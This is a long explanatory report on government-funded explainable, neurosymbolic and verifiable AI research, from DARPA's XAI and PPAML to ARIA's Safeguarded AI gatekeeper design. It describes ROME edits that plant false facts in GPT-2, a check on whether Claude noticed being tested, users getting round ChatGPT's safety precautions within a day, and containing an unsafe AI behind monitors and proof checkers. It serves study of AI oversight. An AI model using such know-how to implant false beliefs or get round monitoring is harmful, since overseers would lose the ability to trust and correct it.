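XAI's teams ran many user studies, but researchers elsewhere seem to run few. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had a title or abstract with a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". Three people read each of the 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, included a test of the method on people.

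The percentage is almost certainly too low. The search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not before "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study" would count as untested. Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five used real users. That is probably nearer the truth for good conferences, but it is still poor for a field whose central claim is that people will understand its output.

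The papers the team read give firmer evidence. Of the 237 on topic, 109 used the language of human testing but tested no one. Thirteen of the papers that tested people did not report how many. Some relied on two or three experts, and many asked only whether participants found the explanation explainable. The 4-Towers players could have said yes to that question and still mispredicted the agent's next move.

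Companies also seem to use explanations differently from how DARPA intended. DARPA designed the program for users such as intelligence analysts, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey which found that organisations often used explanations only internally, to troubleshoot their models, and did not show them to users.

### The case for models that need no explaining

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice in courts and hospitals, where mistakes can ruin lives. She wants designers to instead build models that people can read, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

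There is a good logical reason to agree with her. If a short set of rules matched a black box on every case, a hospital could use the rules instead. If the rules don't always match, the explanation is wrong for some patients, and the doctor usually can't tell which ones. A readable model avoids this problem because the doctor can read the actual rules used to make the decision.

Rudin has also proposed that an organisation using a black box for a decision that deeply affects someone's life should have to prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which she co-wrote, accepts that this rule would probably keep black boxes out of most high-stakes decisions.

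In a partial reply, Suh and colleagues argue that a model its designers call readable may still confuse the people who have to use it. They cite evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about methods they helped to create. Several of the papers that failed their check included no human testing, on the grounds that the model was explainable by design. This is a reason to test readable models, but it doesn't support using black boxes.

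A more serious limit is that Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions that don't need frontier AI. A readable model can plausibly match a black box when the input is a patient's age and a dozen test results. But nobody has a readable model that writes software or answers open-ended questions as well as a large language model, so frontier labs could easily meet Rudin's burden of proof for most of their products.

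### From labelled units to edited facts

XAI's influence is clearest in network dissection, a method that matches units inside a network to concepts such as wheels. DARPA did not fund its invention. Bau, Zhou and colleagues published the method in *Network Dissection* in April 2017, a month before XAI's teams began work. The NSF, the Office of Naval Research and several companies funded that paper. DARPA's contract first appears in the acknowledgements of the extended version from that November, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*.

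One experiment in the original paper bears on DARPA's assumption that more accurate models are harder to explain. The team replaced the 256 units in one layer with mixtures of those units. A later layer can exactly reverse the mixing, so the network's answers need not change, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate even though one is much easier to interpret.

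With XAI funding, the MIT group moved from labelling units to changing them. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks, which create images. By looking at the images that most activated each of 512 units, a person could find 20 units that caused ugly flaws in about ten minutes. Switching them off cut a standard measure of unrealism from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People preferred the repaired images 72.4% of the time. The researchers could also remove people and curtains from images of conference rooms, but not the chairs, perhaps because the network had learned that a conference room must have them. A later paper, *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), also drew on the program's funding.

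The group then turned to language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model stores a fact such as Pierre Curie's profession. They garbled the name in a prompt so that the model could no longer give the answer, then restored its original internal activity one place at a time to see which places brought the answer back. These were mostly in the middle layers, at the last word of the name.

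Their editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix *W* there by adding the product of a column *u* and a row *v*ᵀ. For an input *x*, the layer's output becomes

(*W* + *uv*ᵀ)*x* = *Wx* + (*v*·*x*)*u*

The column *u* is the change that produces the new answer, and *v*·*x* measures how closely the input matches the chosen subject. If *v*·*x* is 1 for Pierre Curie, the layer's output shifts by all of *u*, and the model now gives his field as medicine. If it is 0.02 for another physicist, Robert Millikan, the output shifts by only 2% of *u*, and the model should still give his field as physics.

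The team tried this on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. After the edit, the model rated the false answer as more likely than the true one essentially every time, and 96.4% of the time when the team reworded the prompt. On related subjects that should not have changed, it still rated the true answer as more likely in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary retraining on the new fact reduced that figure to 40.4%. But ROME edits one fact at a time, and in one direction. A model trained to say that Seattle has a new landmark does not learn that the landmark is in Seattle. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between where tracing locates a fact and where an edit works, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the researchers found where the model stores the fact.

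Researchers still study ROME. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the simple form of a ROME edit, one column times one row, can help investigators identify the edited layer.

David Bau, who worked on all of this, now leads the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) at Northeastern University, for which NSF awarded $9 million in 2024. Most universities cannot afford to run the largest language models, and companies that sell access usually show only the output. NDIF keeps open models loaded on a shared cluster. Researchers send the cluster experiments, such as replacing the activity of one layer, and it runs them without altering the model for anyone else. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) reports that this beats loading the model oneself for models with at least about 3 billion weights. Researchers cannot use the service to examine the internals of closed models such as Claude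 unless the models' owners agree to host something similar.

| Work | Year | XAI money in the acknowledgements? |
|---|---|---|
| *Network Dissection* | April 2017 | No |
| Extended version | November 2017 | Yes |
| *GAN Dissection* | 2018 | Yes |
| *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* | 2019 | Yes |
| ROME | 2022 | Yes, with another DARPA program and the charity Open Philanthropy |
| *NNsight and NDIF* | 2024 | No; mainly the NSF and Open Philanthropy |

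DARPA supported this research for about five years. Other funders had already paid for the idea, and others later paid for the infrastructure. Bau and his colleagues might have found the money elsewhere, since every paper in the table also had other funders, but XAI helped keep the group together while it moved from image recognition to language models.

### Where frontier labs got their methods

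Interpretability at the frontier labs grew mainly from research inside AI companies. Chris Olah and colleagues studied the units of image networks at Google, and Olah continued the work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded. The two groups were in contact, and *GAN Dissection* cites a 2018 article by Olah.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata recalls the early research on Google's InceptionV1 network. Many units looked understandable, but one famous unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none in the last layer made sense. Researchers concluded that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same units when it runs short of space, and they called this superposition.

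Their remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's activity *x* as a sum of features:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f**n**d**n*

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity, and training pushes most of the *f* values to zero for any one input. A researcher then tries to name the few patterns that remain. Anthropic used such features to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, partly to see whether the model recognised when it was being tested. The company also has its own software for inspecting large models, Garçon, so it did not need DARPA's toolkit.

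Like the MIT group, researchers still label a unit or feature by the inputs that activate it most, and switch it off to see what changes. But neither practice began with XAI, since *Network Dissection* predates the program and cites earlier methods for visualising units. The reward bars and most of the program's other methods have no obvious counterpart in the labs' work.

Cammarata now thinks the field gave up on individual units too early. His working hypothesis is that InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret units result mostly from flaws in its design, and he reports that after ordinary improvements, 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer are easy to interpret. *Network Dissection* had earlier found more interpretable units in ResNet, a newer design, than in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), which fits his hypothesis. If he is right about language models too, labs may return to methods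 closer to those DARPA funded.

Newer methods have the same problem that Adebayo and colleagues exposed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects evidence that saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and even some methods that intervene in a network can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance, to criticize their field's standards. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its margin of error, and test it against a rival hypothesis. A lab that relies on such explanations to clear a model for release should be able to show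 that the same procedure finds nothing in a random one.

### A verdict at each level

The program succeeded in producing papers that others still build on, and network dissection led to experiments on language models that nobody had planned in 2016. But DARPA cannot take credit for most of the 18,000 papers on explainable AI. The program's best lesson about method, to test explanations on the people who will use them, has spread slowly.

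The XAITK toolkit is a modest success. It has survived for five years, longer than many research toolkits, and its customer is the Pentagon, which also paid to create it. Somebody regularly updates the software, but the updates don't show how many people use it. NDIF serves a wider group of researchers, but it inherited only people and ideas from XAI, not money or code.

**Use by frontier labs.** XAI has influenced frontier labs indirectly. The labs inspect their models using methods that are related to network dissection and came mostly from their own researchers. They would probably be doing much the same today if DARPA had never funded XAI.

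There is no sign that the program changed how frontier models are built. Labs still train large networks end to end and study them afterwards, and even the program's most influential work starts with a network that has already been trained.

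## What came of DARPA's attempts to combine learning with probability and logic?

Most of XAI's teams started with a neural network and tried to understand it. DARPA has also paid researchers to build AI on other foundations, so that people could read it or check it from the start. The first of these programs, Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning (PPAML), began four years before XAI.

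When DARPA announced PPAML in March 2013, each new use of machine learning needed a team of scarce specialists who built their own tools. Kathleen Fisher, the program's manager, also ran HACMS, a program on provably secure software. DARPA (2013) reported that she wanted to do for machine learning what high-level programming languages had done for software fifty years earlier. DARPA's *PPAML* lists aims including shorter and more readable code, lower costs, and models that use more of what experts already know. The agency planned 46 months of work.

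### A model in five lines

A probabilistic programming language lets a developer describe a situation that involves chance and leaves the calculations to the software, as Cronin (2013), in *What is probabilistic programming?*, explained when the program began. Here is an invented program for the parcel drone, whose camera has a detector for helicopter pads:

```
pad  = flip(0.10)
worn = flip(0.30)
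p    = 0.05 if not pad else (0.40 if worn else 0.90)
observe(flip(p) == True)
return pad
```

The first line means that one roof in ten has a pad, and the second that paint is worn on three roofs in ten. The third gives the chance that the detector fires, which is 90% for a freshly painted pad, 40% for a worn one and 5% for a roof with no pad. The fourth records that the detector has fired, and the last is a query about whether there is a pad.

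Working backward from an observation to its likely causes is called inference. This program is small enough for the software to go through every case:

| Pad? | Paint worn? | Chance of this case | Chance the detector fires | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.0630 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.0120 |
| No | No | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.0315 |
| No | Yes | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.0135 |

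The products add up to 0.12, and the two rows with a pad account for 0.075 of that, so the chance of a pad is 0.075 / 0.12, or 62.5%. If the fourth line recorded no detection, the same program would give a 2.8% chance. Because every number in the program has a specific meaning, an engineer who learns that the city has repainted its pads can correct the second line without retraining anything.

But the number of cases doubles with every unknown, so much of PPAML's research went into approximations.

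One family of methods, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves among the cases at random. Suppose the software is at the first row of the table and picks the third as a possible next step. The third row's product is half as large, so the software makes the move half the time, while it always makes the reverse move when that is picked. In the long run it visits each row in proportion to the row's product, without ever adding up all the products. The simplest versions rerun the whole program at every step. At Stanford, a team led by Noah Goodman had the software save the results of earlier function calls and rerun only what had changed, which made each step 20 to 100 times faster on several common models. Goodman (2019) describes this work in *Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, his final report to the government.

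David Blei's team at Princeton worked on variational inference, which replaces the wandering with optimisation. The software picks a simple family of probability distributions *q* over the unknowns *z*, and adjusts *q* to make this quantity as large as possible for the data *x*:

*L*(*q*) = E*q*[log *p*(*x*, *z*)] + *H*(*q*)

The first term is high when *q* favours explanations that fit the data. The second, the entropy, is high when *q* spreads probability across many explanations. Maximising their sum moves *q* toward the true answer, as far as the chosen family allows. The method is often much faster than random sampling, but Blei (2019) acknowledges in *The Next Generation of Probabilistic Programming* that it typically understates how uncertain the answer is. If these probabilities were used to keep a drone away from a hospital, that overconfidence could let it fly too close.

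### Who uses the languages now

PPAML supported several languages at once, some of them new and some already in use.

| Language | Team paid by PPAML | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Figaro | Charles River Analytics | Added inference algorithms to its existing language |
| WebPPL | Stanford | Created a language that runs in a web browser |
| Pyro | Stanford, with Uber's AI laboratory | Created a language on top of PyTorch, a deep learning library |
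| Edward | Princeton | Created a language on top of TensorFlow, Google's deep learning library |
| Stan | Princeton | Added automatic variational inference to an existing language |

Charles River Analytics, which later took part in XAI, says its contract was worth over $5.7 million. The company connected Figaro to BLOG, a language from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. According to the company's *APPRIL*, users used Figaro to combine data from several sensors and to work out which malware descended from which.

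Stan is the clearest example of a PPAML tool still in use, though it was first released before the program started. Blei's team contributed ADVI, a method that works out the inference algorithm when a scientist supplies only a model and a dataset, and used it to analyse 1.7 million taxi journeys. According to NumFOCUS's *Stan*, thousands of people in the sciences, engineering and business rely on the software, and ADVI is still among its methods. Stan's users and developers were due to meet for a conference in Sweden in August 2026, and the developers released a new version the following month.

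The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) models epidemics with NumPyro, a sister project of Pyro. The CDC's *PyRenew* estimates today's new infections from recent ones and *R*, the number of people each case goes on to infect. An epidemiologist who thinks the model has *R* wrong can change the assumption behind it, which is very close to what DARPA wanted in 2013. WebPPL found a smaller following among cognitive scientists, who use it to model how people reason.

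These are good results as usable tools, but none of the languages became the standard way to build an image recogniser or a chatbot, because somebody has to write the model. The five-line program above assumes a working pad detector. Nobody knows how to write down, line by line, how a helicopter pad produces the pixels in a photograph taken at dusk in the rain, whereas a neural network learns this from examples.

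PPAML's own researchers saw the advantage of neural networks. Goodman's team trained them to guess the unknowns from the data, so that the slower probabilistic calculation could start near the answer. In one computer graphics application, this let programs produce satisfactory images up to ten times faster. The team began Pyro because it could not make WebPPL run large networks quickly enough. Deep learning influenced probabilistic programming more than the other way around, and by the end of the program the probabilistic languages were running on libraries that Google and Facebook had built for deep learning.

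### The third wave

In a 2017 talk, John Launchbury, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, sorted AI into three waves. In the first, experts wrote rules by hand, as they did for tax software and chess programs. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project belonged to this era. The second wave was statistical learning, including deep networks. Launchbury called the third "contextual adaptation". Systems in this wave would build models that explained how the world worked and use them to cope with new situations.

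His example was handwriting. A second-wave system learns to recognise characters from tens of thousands of labelled examples. A third-wave system would have a model of how a hand moves a pen, so it might need only one or two examples of each character. It could also show the strokes that led it to read a mark as a 4 and not a 9. A probabilistic program can express this kind of model.

DARPA made the third wave its official direction in September 2018, when it announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years. The total covered existing programs as well as new ones, so not all of it was new money. The campaign also included XAI.

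Less than two years later, OpenAI's GPT-3 learned new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. It was a second-wave system by Launchbury's definition, a network trained on statistics of text, but it had one of the abilities he had assigned to the third wave. Its successors adapted to unfamiliar problems, wrote working software and reasoned through long arguments. These abilities came mainly from larger networks, more data and further training, rather than from the explicit models of the world that DARPA had expected they would require.

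The other half of the forecast has held up better. Launchbury's handwriting system would explain its answer by showing the model it had used. A language model will also explain its answer if asked, but its explanation, like those of XAI's captioning networks, need not match how it reached the answer. The third wave was meant to make AI both more capable and easier to understand, but scaling up has only made it more capable.

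### Machine Common Sense

Machine Common Sense, a program from AI Next, allows a more direct comparison. David Gunning launched it in 2018 while he was still managing XAI, and it had two parts. In one, teams built systems that learned everyday knowledge by reading and tested them on questions from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. In the other, teams tried to reproduce what babies know about objects, places and other people.

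HellaSwag, one of the reading tests, gives the start of a description and asks which of four endings makes sense. When Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues introduced it in *HellaSwag* (2019), people got over 95% right and the best model got less than 48%, compared with 25% for guessing. In 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4, which was not a product of DARPA's program. OpenAI had not set out to build a store of common sense. The questions had been public for four years by then, so some may have been in the training data. Even so, it is hard to argue that this kind of common sense needed its own architecture.

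In *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed simple animations to 11-month-olds and to neural networks. The babies expected a character to keep going after the same object when the object moved, and to take an efficient route. The networks did not learn these expectations. But they were fairly small and trained on similar animations, so their failure is little evidence of what a much larger model would do.

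Scaling therefore worked better on the part of the program where the comparison is fair. The program's lasting contribution may have been its tests. Funding a benchmark produces something useful whichever approach passes it, which isn't true of funding a single architecture.

### Putting limits on a learned component

Assured Autonomy, which DARPA described as an outgrowth of XAI, took neural networks as they were and tried to prove properties of the machines that contained them. *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) describes one of its projects, at the University of Pennsylvania, which involved a small racing car.

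The car had a laser scanner that measured the distance to the walls in many directions, and a network turned these distances into steering. The team wanted to prove that the car would never hit a wall. Its method relied on a convenient fact about the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that some networks use for the fixed step σ in each layer:

dσ/d*x* = σ(1 − σ)

Physicists describe a moving car with equations of the same general type, which give the rate at which something changes. The team could therefore rewrite the network as a set of such equations and join them to the equations for the car. Existing software then computed a region guaranteed to contain every position the car could reach from a range of starting positions. If the region never touched a wall, the car was safe from every starting position in the range, including those nobody had tested.

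The team trained a dozen networks and found that the best verification tools could handle about 40 laser beams, while the real scanner had 1,081. The difficulty grows quickly because a small change in the car's position can make a beam hit a different wall, and the software has to follow each possibility.

In experiments with a real car, the networks that did well in verification also tended to drive safely where the surroundings resembled the mathematical model. But the scanner sometimes returned faulty readings that the equations did not describe, so the proofs did not cover them, just as with the tailwind in the braking example. Such proofs are much harder to obtain for networks that process camera images with millions of pixels than for those that process laser scans, so for most learned components engineers have to rely on monitors and backup controllers instead.

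Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) was meant to change the component so that the proofs would be easier. Guy Van den Broeck and Kai-Wei Chang at UCLA received $2.8 million over three years, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Computer Scientist Receives $2.8M DARPA Grant to Demonstrate New AI Model* (2024). Van den Broeck specialises in probabilistic models that can answer certain questions exactly and quickly.

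ANSR money helped pay for Ctrl-G, which makes a language model obey a rule about its output. Zhang, Kung and colleagues describe it in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024). The rule might be that a sentence must contain certain words, or have a certain length. A language model writes one word at a time and cannot easily tell whether its next word will make the rule impossible to satisfy later. Ctrl-G trains a second, much simpler model to imitate the first. The simple model can add up the probabilities of all possible continuations, which nobody can do for a large network. Ctrl-G then weights each candidate word:

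*p*(word | text so far, rule) ∝ *p*LM(word | text so far) × *p*simple(rule will hold | text so far, word)

Suppose the sentence must mention a hospital, and the language model gives "park" a probability of 0.8 and "hospital" 0.2 as the next word. The simple model estimates a 10% chance that the sentence will mention a hospital if the next word is "park", and a 100% chance if it is "hospital". Multiplying each word's probability by this chance gives 0.08 for "park" and 0.2 for "hospital", so after rescaling "hospital" has a probability of about 71%. If only one word remains, "park" gets a probability of zero. The finished sentence therefore always follows the rule, even when the simple model's earlier estimates are poor.

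When people judged the results of a text-editing task, a language model with 7 billion weights using Ctrl-G had a satisfaction rate more than 30% higher than that of GPT-4, a far more capable model in general. Few programs in this area have produced a guarantee that works on an actual language model, as Ctrl-G does. But the guarantee covers only form, so Ctrl-G can ensure that a medical answer mentions a drug's side effects, but not that the answer is true. DARPA had also asked for hybrids of learning and symbols, whereas Ctrl-G uses an ordinary language model and applies logic to its output from outside.

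### CLARA and the objection to tacked-on logic

CLARA, DARPA's newest program in this line, seeks systems in which logic plays a part in both how the model learns and how it reaches each answer. In its answers to applicants, DARPA (2026) said it is not enough for a trained model to send requests to a separate reasoning program, because the reasoning is then tacked on. Language models are allowed as components, since they are a kind of neural network.

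Grosof gives DeepProbLog, an existing research language, as an example of the second kind. Its standard exercise is to add two handwritten digits. The system is given two images and only the sum of their digits. A neural network assigns probabilities to the possible digits in each image, and a written rule says that the answer is the first digit plus the second. Suppose the correct sum is 3, and the network gives the first image a 0.7 probability of being a 1 and 0.3 of being a 7, and the second a 0.8 probability of being a 2 and 0.2 of being a 5. Only 1 and 2 add up to 3, so the system gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability, which requires raising the probabilities of the 1 and the 2. The rule therefore allows the network to learn to recognize digits from their sums, without a label for each image.

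This shows how knowledge can stand in for data, but the researcher already knew the rule for addition. DARPA tells applicants not to assume they will be given the rules for their own problem, and it expects teams to learn some of the structure from data. That is much harder, and earlier hybrids tended to do poorly at it.

Logic can do very well where the rules are already on paper. Grosof cites a pilot he worked on in 2015, which checked transactions against a Federal Reserve regulation for banks. By his figures, it was about 1,000 times faster than the existing process, with about a hundredth of the false alarms, and it produced a proof that a compliance officer could read. The drop in false alarms is more impressive than the speedup, because the existing process was essentially manual and almost any working software would have been much faster.

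Besides the requirements for proofs and computing time, DARPA wants each system from TA1, the technical area for new methods, to make more reliable decisions than a conventionally built system, including in unusual cases. The evaluators will also set problems for two hackathons, with prizes totaling at most $60,000.

The plan looks weak on how it would test the claim that people will understand the proofs. One applicant asked whether teams should arrange studies with human participants to check this, and DARPA replied that it did not expect development teams to need the ethical approval such studies require. Yet experience in XAI showed that explanations need careful user studies. The independent evaluators could still run them, but the designers would then learn of any problem late.

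The second is that each team proposes its own task, data and best existing system to beat, which the evaluators then review. A team could meet every target by outperforming an older specialised system, without anyone testing a current language model with access to a reasoning program on the same task.

That comparison matters more now than when DARPA planned the program. The most successful tacked-on systems pair a language model with a proof checker such as Lean. The model writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and the checker either accepts it or reports an error, which the model uses to try again. Nobody has to trust or understand the model, because the checker's small core accepts only valid steps. In 2026 such systems produced machine-checked solutions to problems in mathematics and computer science that had been open for decades.

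DARPA calls this arrangement importantly limited, but on problems that can be stated exactly, it now performs far better than any hybrid built on logic. DARPA's objection still applies to other problems. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from a list of facts, but not that a grey shape in an image is a school bus, and most military decisions depend on facts of that sort.

CLARA has the same difficulty. An applicant pointed out that a guarantee based on probabilities is only as good as the probabilities, and asked how likely it would have to be that terrorists were using a school before a system could target a school bus. DARPA answered that the systems should report how uncertain their probabilities are, for example by giving upper and lower bounds. That would help a commander, but somebody would still have to choose the threshold, and the bounds would still come from a learned component.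 The stronger argument for building logic in is that a system might learn from fewer examples and let people correct its knowledge directly. In its second phase, CLARA will measure whether systems learn from fewer examples.

CLARA's funding is modest for its ambition. Each team receives at most about $1 million a year, which has to cover its computing. Charles River's PPAML contract was worth about $1.5 million a year, when leading models were far cheaper to train. CLARA's teams can show that an idea works on a small scale, but they cannot test whether it works at the scale of a frontier model.

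DARPA is funding CLARA through a fast-track scheme meant to make awards within 120 days of a call, according to DARPA's *Disruptioneering acquisition technique to make awards in fewer than 120 days*. After extending the proposal deadline, DARPA aimed to make the awards on 16 June 2026, 126 days after the call. If work began as planned on 22 June, the teams are now near the end of the second of eight three-month steps. The first phase would then finish in September 2027, and the program in June 2028.

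## How was Safeguarded AI meant to guarantee safety?

CLARA's teams are supposed to build logic into the model itself. Safeguarded AI's original plan was instead to leave the most powerful models opaque and let them act only through something simpler that people could check. David Dalrymple described the plan in *Safeguarded AI: constructing guaranteed safety* (2024), the program's first thesis. A few months later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) placed it in a wider family of designs. The paper's 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

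Their case starts from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Any test covers a finite list of situations, and Dalrymple wanted a statement about all of them. For every starting condition *C* in a large set of plausible ones, he wanted proof that

P(something unsafe happens | *C*) ≤ *p*

where people choose the limit *p* in advance. He called the arrangement that would enforce this a gatekeeper. ARIA's program page compared the guarantees it would provide to those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

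### From world model to running controller

One use Dalrymple suggested was balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. A grid company might want an AI to decide, every few seconds, how much power its batteries should release.

Engineers first work with AI assistants to write a world model of the grid. The assistants take figures from spreadsheets and scientific papers and propose pieces of the model. The engineers review every change, much as programmers review each other's code. Dalrymple wanted assistants of roughly human-level ability. Every later step depends on the model, so people have to be able to audit it.

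A grid model needs differential equations for the frequency, probabilities for demand and plain rules for switches. The program would therefore fund a new language that could combine all three. Researchers would supply the language, and AI and experts would use it to write the descriptions. Dalrymple did not want researchers to list the kinds of things in the world, as the builders of early AI had tried to do.

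The specification comes next. It has to refer to outcomes in the world model, because a rule about the controller's inputs and outputs cannot mention a blackout. Dalrymple gave this example:

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts, but would not be if it did nothing) < 0.0001

Comparing the AI with doing nothing avoids blaming it for every accident near the grid, but it can set too low a standard. If the batteries did nothing during a shortage, the city might black out. An AI that caused the same blackout by mistake would meet the specification, because it would harm only people who would have been harmed anyway. The grid's current controller would be a better baseline.

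A much more powerful AI then designs the controller. ARIA's April 2025 call for machine learning proposals describes this AI as unsafe to deploy directly, so it works in a sealed environment. Along with the controller, it has to produce a proof certificate, a mathematical object that shows the controller meets the specification and takes little computation to check. Whenever verification finds conditions in which the controller fails, the next round of training includes them.

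A proof checker examines the certificate. The checker is ordinary software, small enough for people to verify, and Dalrymple and colleagues think a few hundred lines of code would be enough. As with Lean, the AI can try again if the checker rejects its certificate, and nobody has to trust the AI.

The approved controller runs with a monitor and a simple backup, as the parcel drone did, but this monitor compares incoming data with the world model. In one version Dalrymple cites, software checks before every action that the backup could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once. The previous check already confirmed that the backup can reach a safe state from there, so the main controller needs no long-term guarantee of its own.

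### One certificate, step by step

Suppose the engineers summarise the state of the grid as a whole-number risk level, where 10 means a blackout. In their world model, the level rises by 1 with probability 0.25 and falls by 1 with probability 0.75 at each step. It starts at 0 and can go below 0. How likely is it ever to reach 10?

Simulation is a poor way to find out. In 100,000 runs the engineers would see only a blackout or two, and no run lasts forever. The AI instead proposes a function:

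*V*(*x*) = 3^(*x*−10)

The checker confirms that *V* is never negative and that it equals 1 at level 10. It also confirms that a step leaves *V* unchanged on average. A rise multiplies *V* by 3 and a fall divides it by 3, so the average after one step is

0.25 × 3*V* + 0.75 × *V*/3 = 0.75*V* + 0.25*V* = *V*

At level 0, *V* is 3^(−10), and its average stays at that value however long the grid runs. If *q* is the chance of ever reaching level 10, the runs that reach it contribute *q* × 1 to the average, and the other runs cannot reduce the average because *V* is never negative. So *q* is at most 3^(−10), which is 1 in 59,049, or about 0.0017%.

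Finding *V* was the hard part. For a real grid, *V* might be a neural network that takes days to train. Dalrymple lists certificates of this general type, called supermartingales, among those the program's software should accept.

If the true probability of a rise during a heatwave is 0.4, the chance of a blackout becomes (0.4/0.6)^10, or about 1.7%, roughly a thousand times the proven limit. The proof is still valid, but it relies on a world model that is wrong, as in the example of the drone and the tailwind.

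The proof also depends on the level being free to fall below 0. If 0 is the lowest possible level, the grid keeps returning to it and climbing again, and eventually it reaches 10. The checker would then reject *V*, because *V* would rise on average whenever the level is 0. The chance of a blackout within *N* steps would still be at most (1 + *N*/2)/59,049, or about 0.85% for 1,000 steps. Guarantees with a time limit can still be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless a new proof covers the next period.

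### Three areas and £59 million

Dalrymple split the work into three technical areas, each meant to disprove a different objection. TA1 (Scaffolding) was aimed at the claim that nobody can specify safety in the real world, TA2 (Machine Learning) at the claim that a provably safe controller could not compete with an ordinary one, and TA3 (Applications) at the claim that companies would buy mainstream AI regardless.

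The thesis doesn't list a budget for each area, but the calls for proposals do. An Innovate UK notice covers the theory work, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* covers the work on who should set the specifications. ARIA (2025) offered money for the software, and ARIA's August 2024 call for applications gives the figures for TA3.

| Technical area | Part | Funding offered | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
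| TA1 (Scaffolding) | Theory | Up to £3.5m for the first year | Languages for models, specifications and proofs |
| | Backend and human-computer interfaces | £14.2m | Software to store, check and review them |
| | Sociotechnical integration | £3.4m | Ways to decide which risks are acceptable |
| TA2 (Machine Learning) | Planning | £1m | Up to five teams write full proposals |
| | Main award | £18m | One non-profit builds the AI components |
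| TA3 (Applications) | Pilots | £5.4m | About ten teams study possible uses |
| | Products | £8.4m (£8.2m elsewhere in the same call) | Two to four teams build working systems |

These add up to about £54 million of the program's £59 million. The rest presumably included later years of theory.

The TA1 software was to be open source, but TA2 was to work under tight security because a method that makes AI meet any specification will also make it meet a malicious one. ARIA wanted a single non-profit with strong governance to hold the results, and warned applicants that it might pick nobody. It later cancelled TA2.

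The software teams were due to finish in August or September 2027, and the applications teams were to deliver products or real pilots by the end of that year. The applications teams could use prototypes before the software was finished, but a grid operator would have had only a few months to learn to trust the final tools.

ARIA also asked for easier problems, ones that scientists already understand in principle and in which small differences in starting conditions do not greatly change the outcome. This is sensible for a first demonstration, though success on such problems would be weak evidence that the approach works on messier ones.

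### What the world model leaves out

Andrew Dickson made the most detailed case against the plan in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He points out that engineers verified the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover, but nobody proved that the rover would land. In one analysis he cites, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which the researchers had chosen for its simplicity. Dickson concludes that proofs about the physical world will at best apply to rough approximations of it over short periods.

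Nora Ammann, who then worked under Dalrymple on the program, replied to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but says the model only has to be true, not precise. A model that predicts a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful even if it can't predict the exact temperature. Such a cautious model is called a sound over-approximation.

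In the blackout example, the engineers could say only that the probability of a rise is between 0.25 and 0.4. The old certificate no longer passes, so the AI has to find another, such as 1.5^(*x*−10). Its average stays the same if the probability is 0.4 and falls if the probability is lower. The proven limit is now 1.5^(−10), or about 1.7%. This is a thousand times weaker than the old limit, but it still holds during the heatwave. If the engineers cannot rule out a probability of 0.5, no useful limit is left, because at that probability the level is certain to reach 10 eventually.

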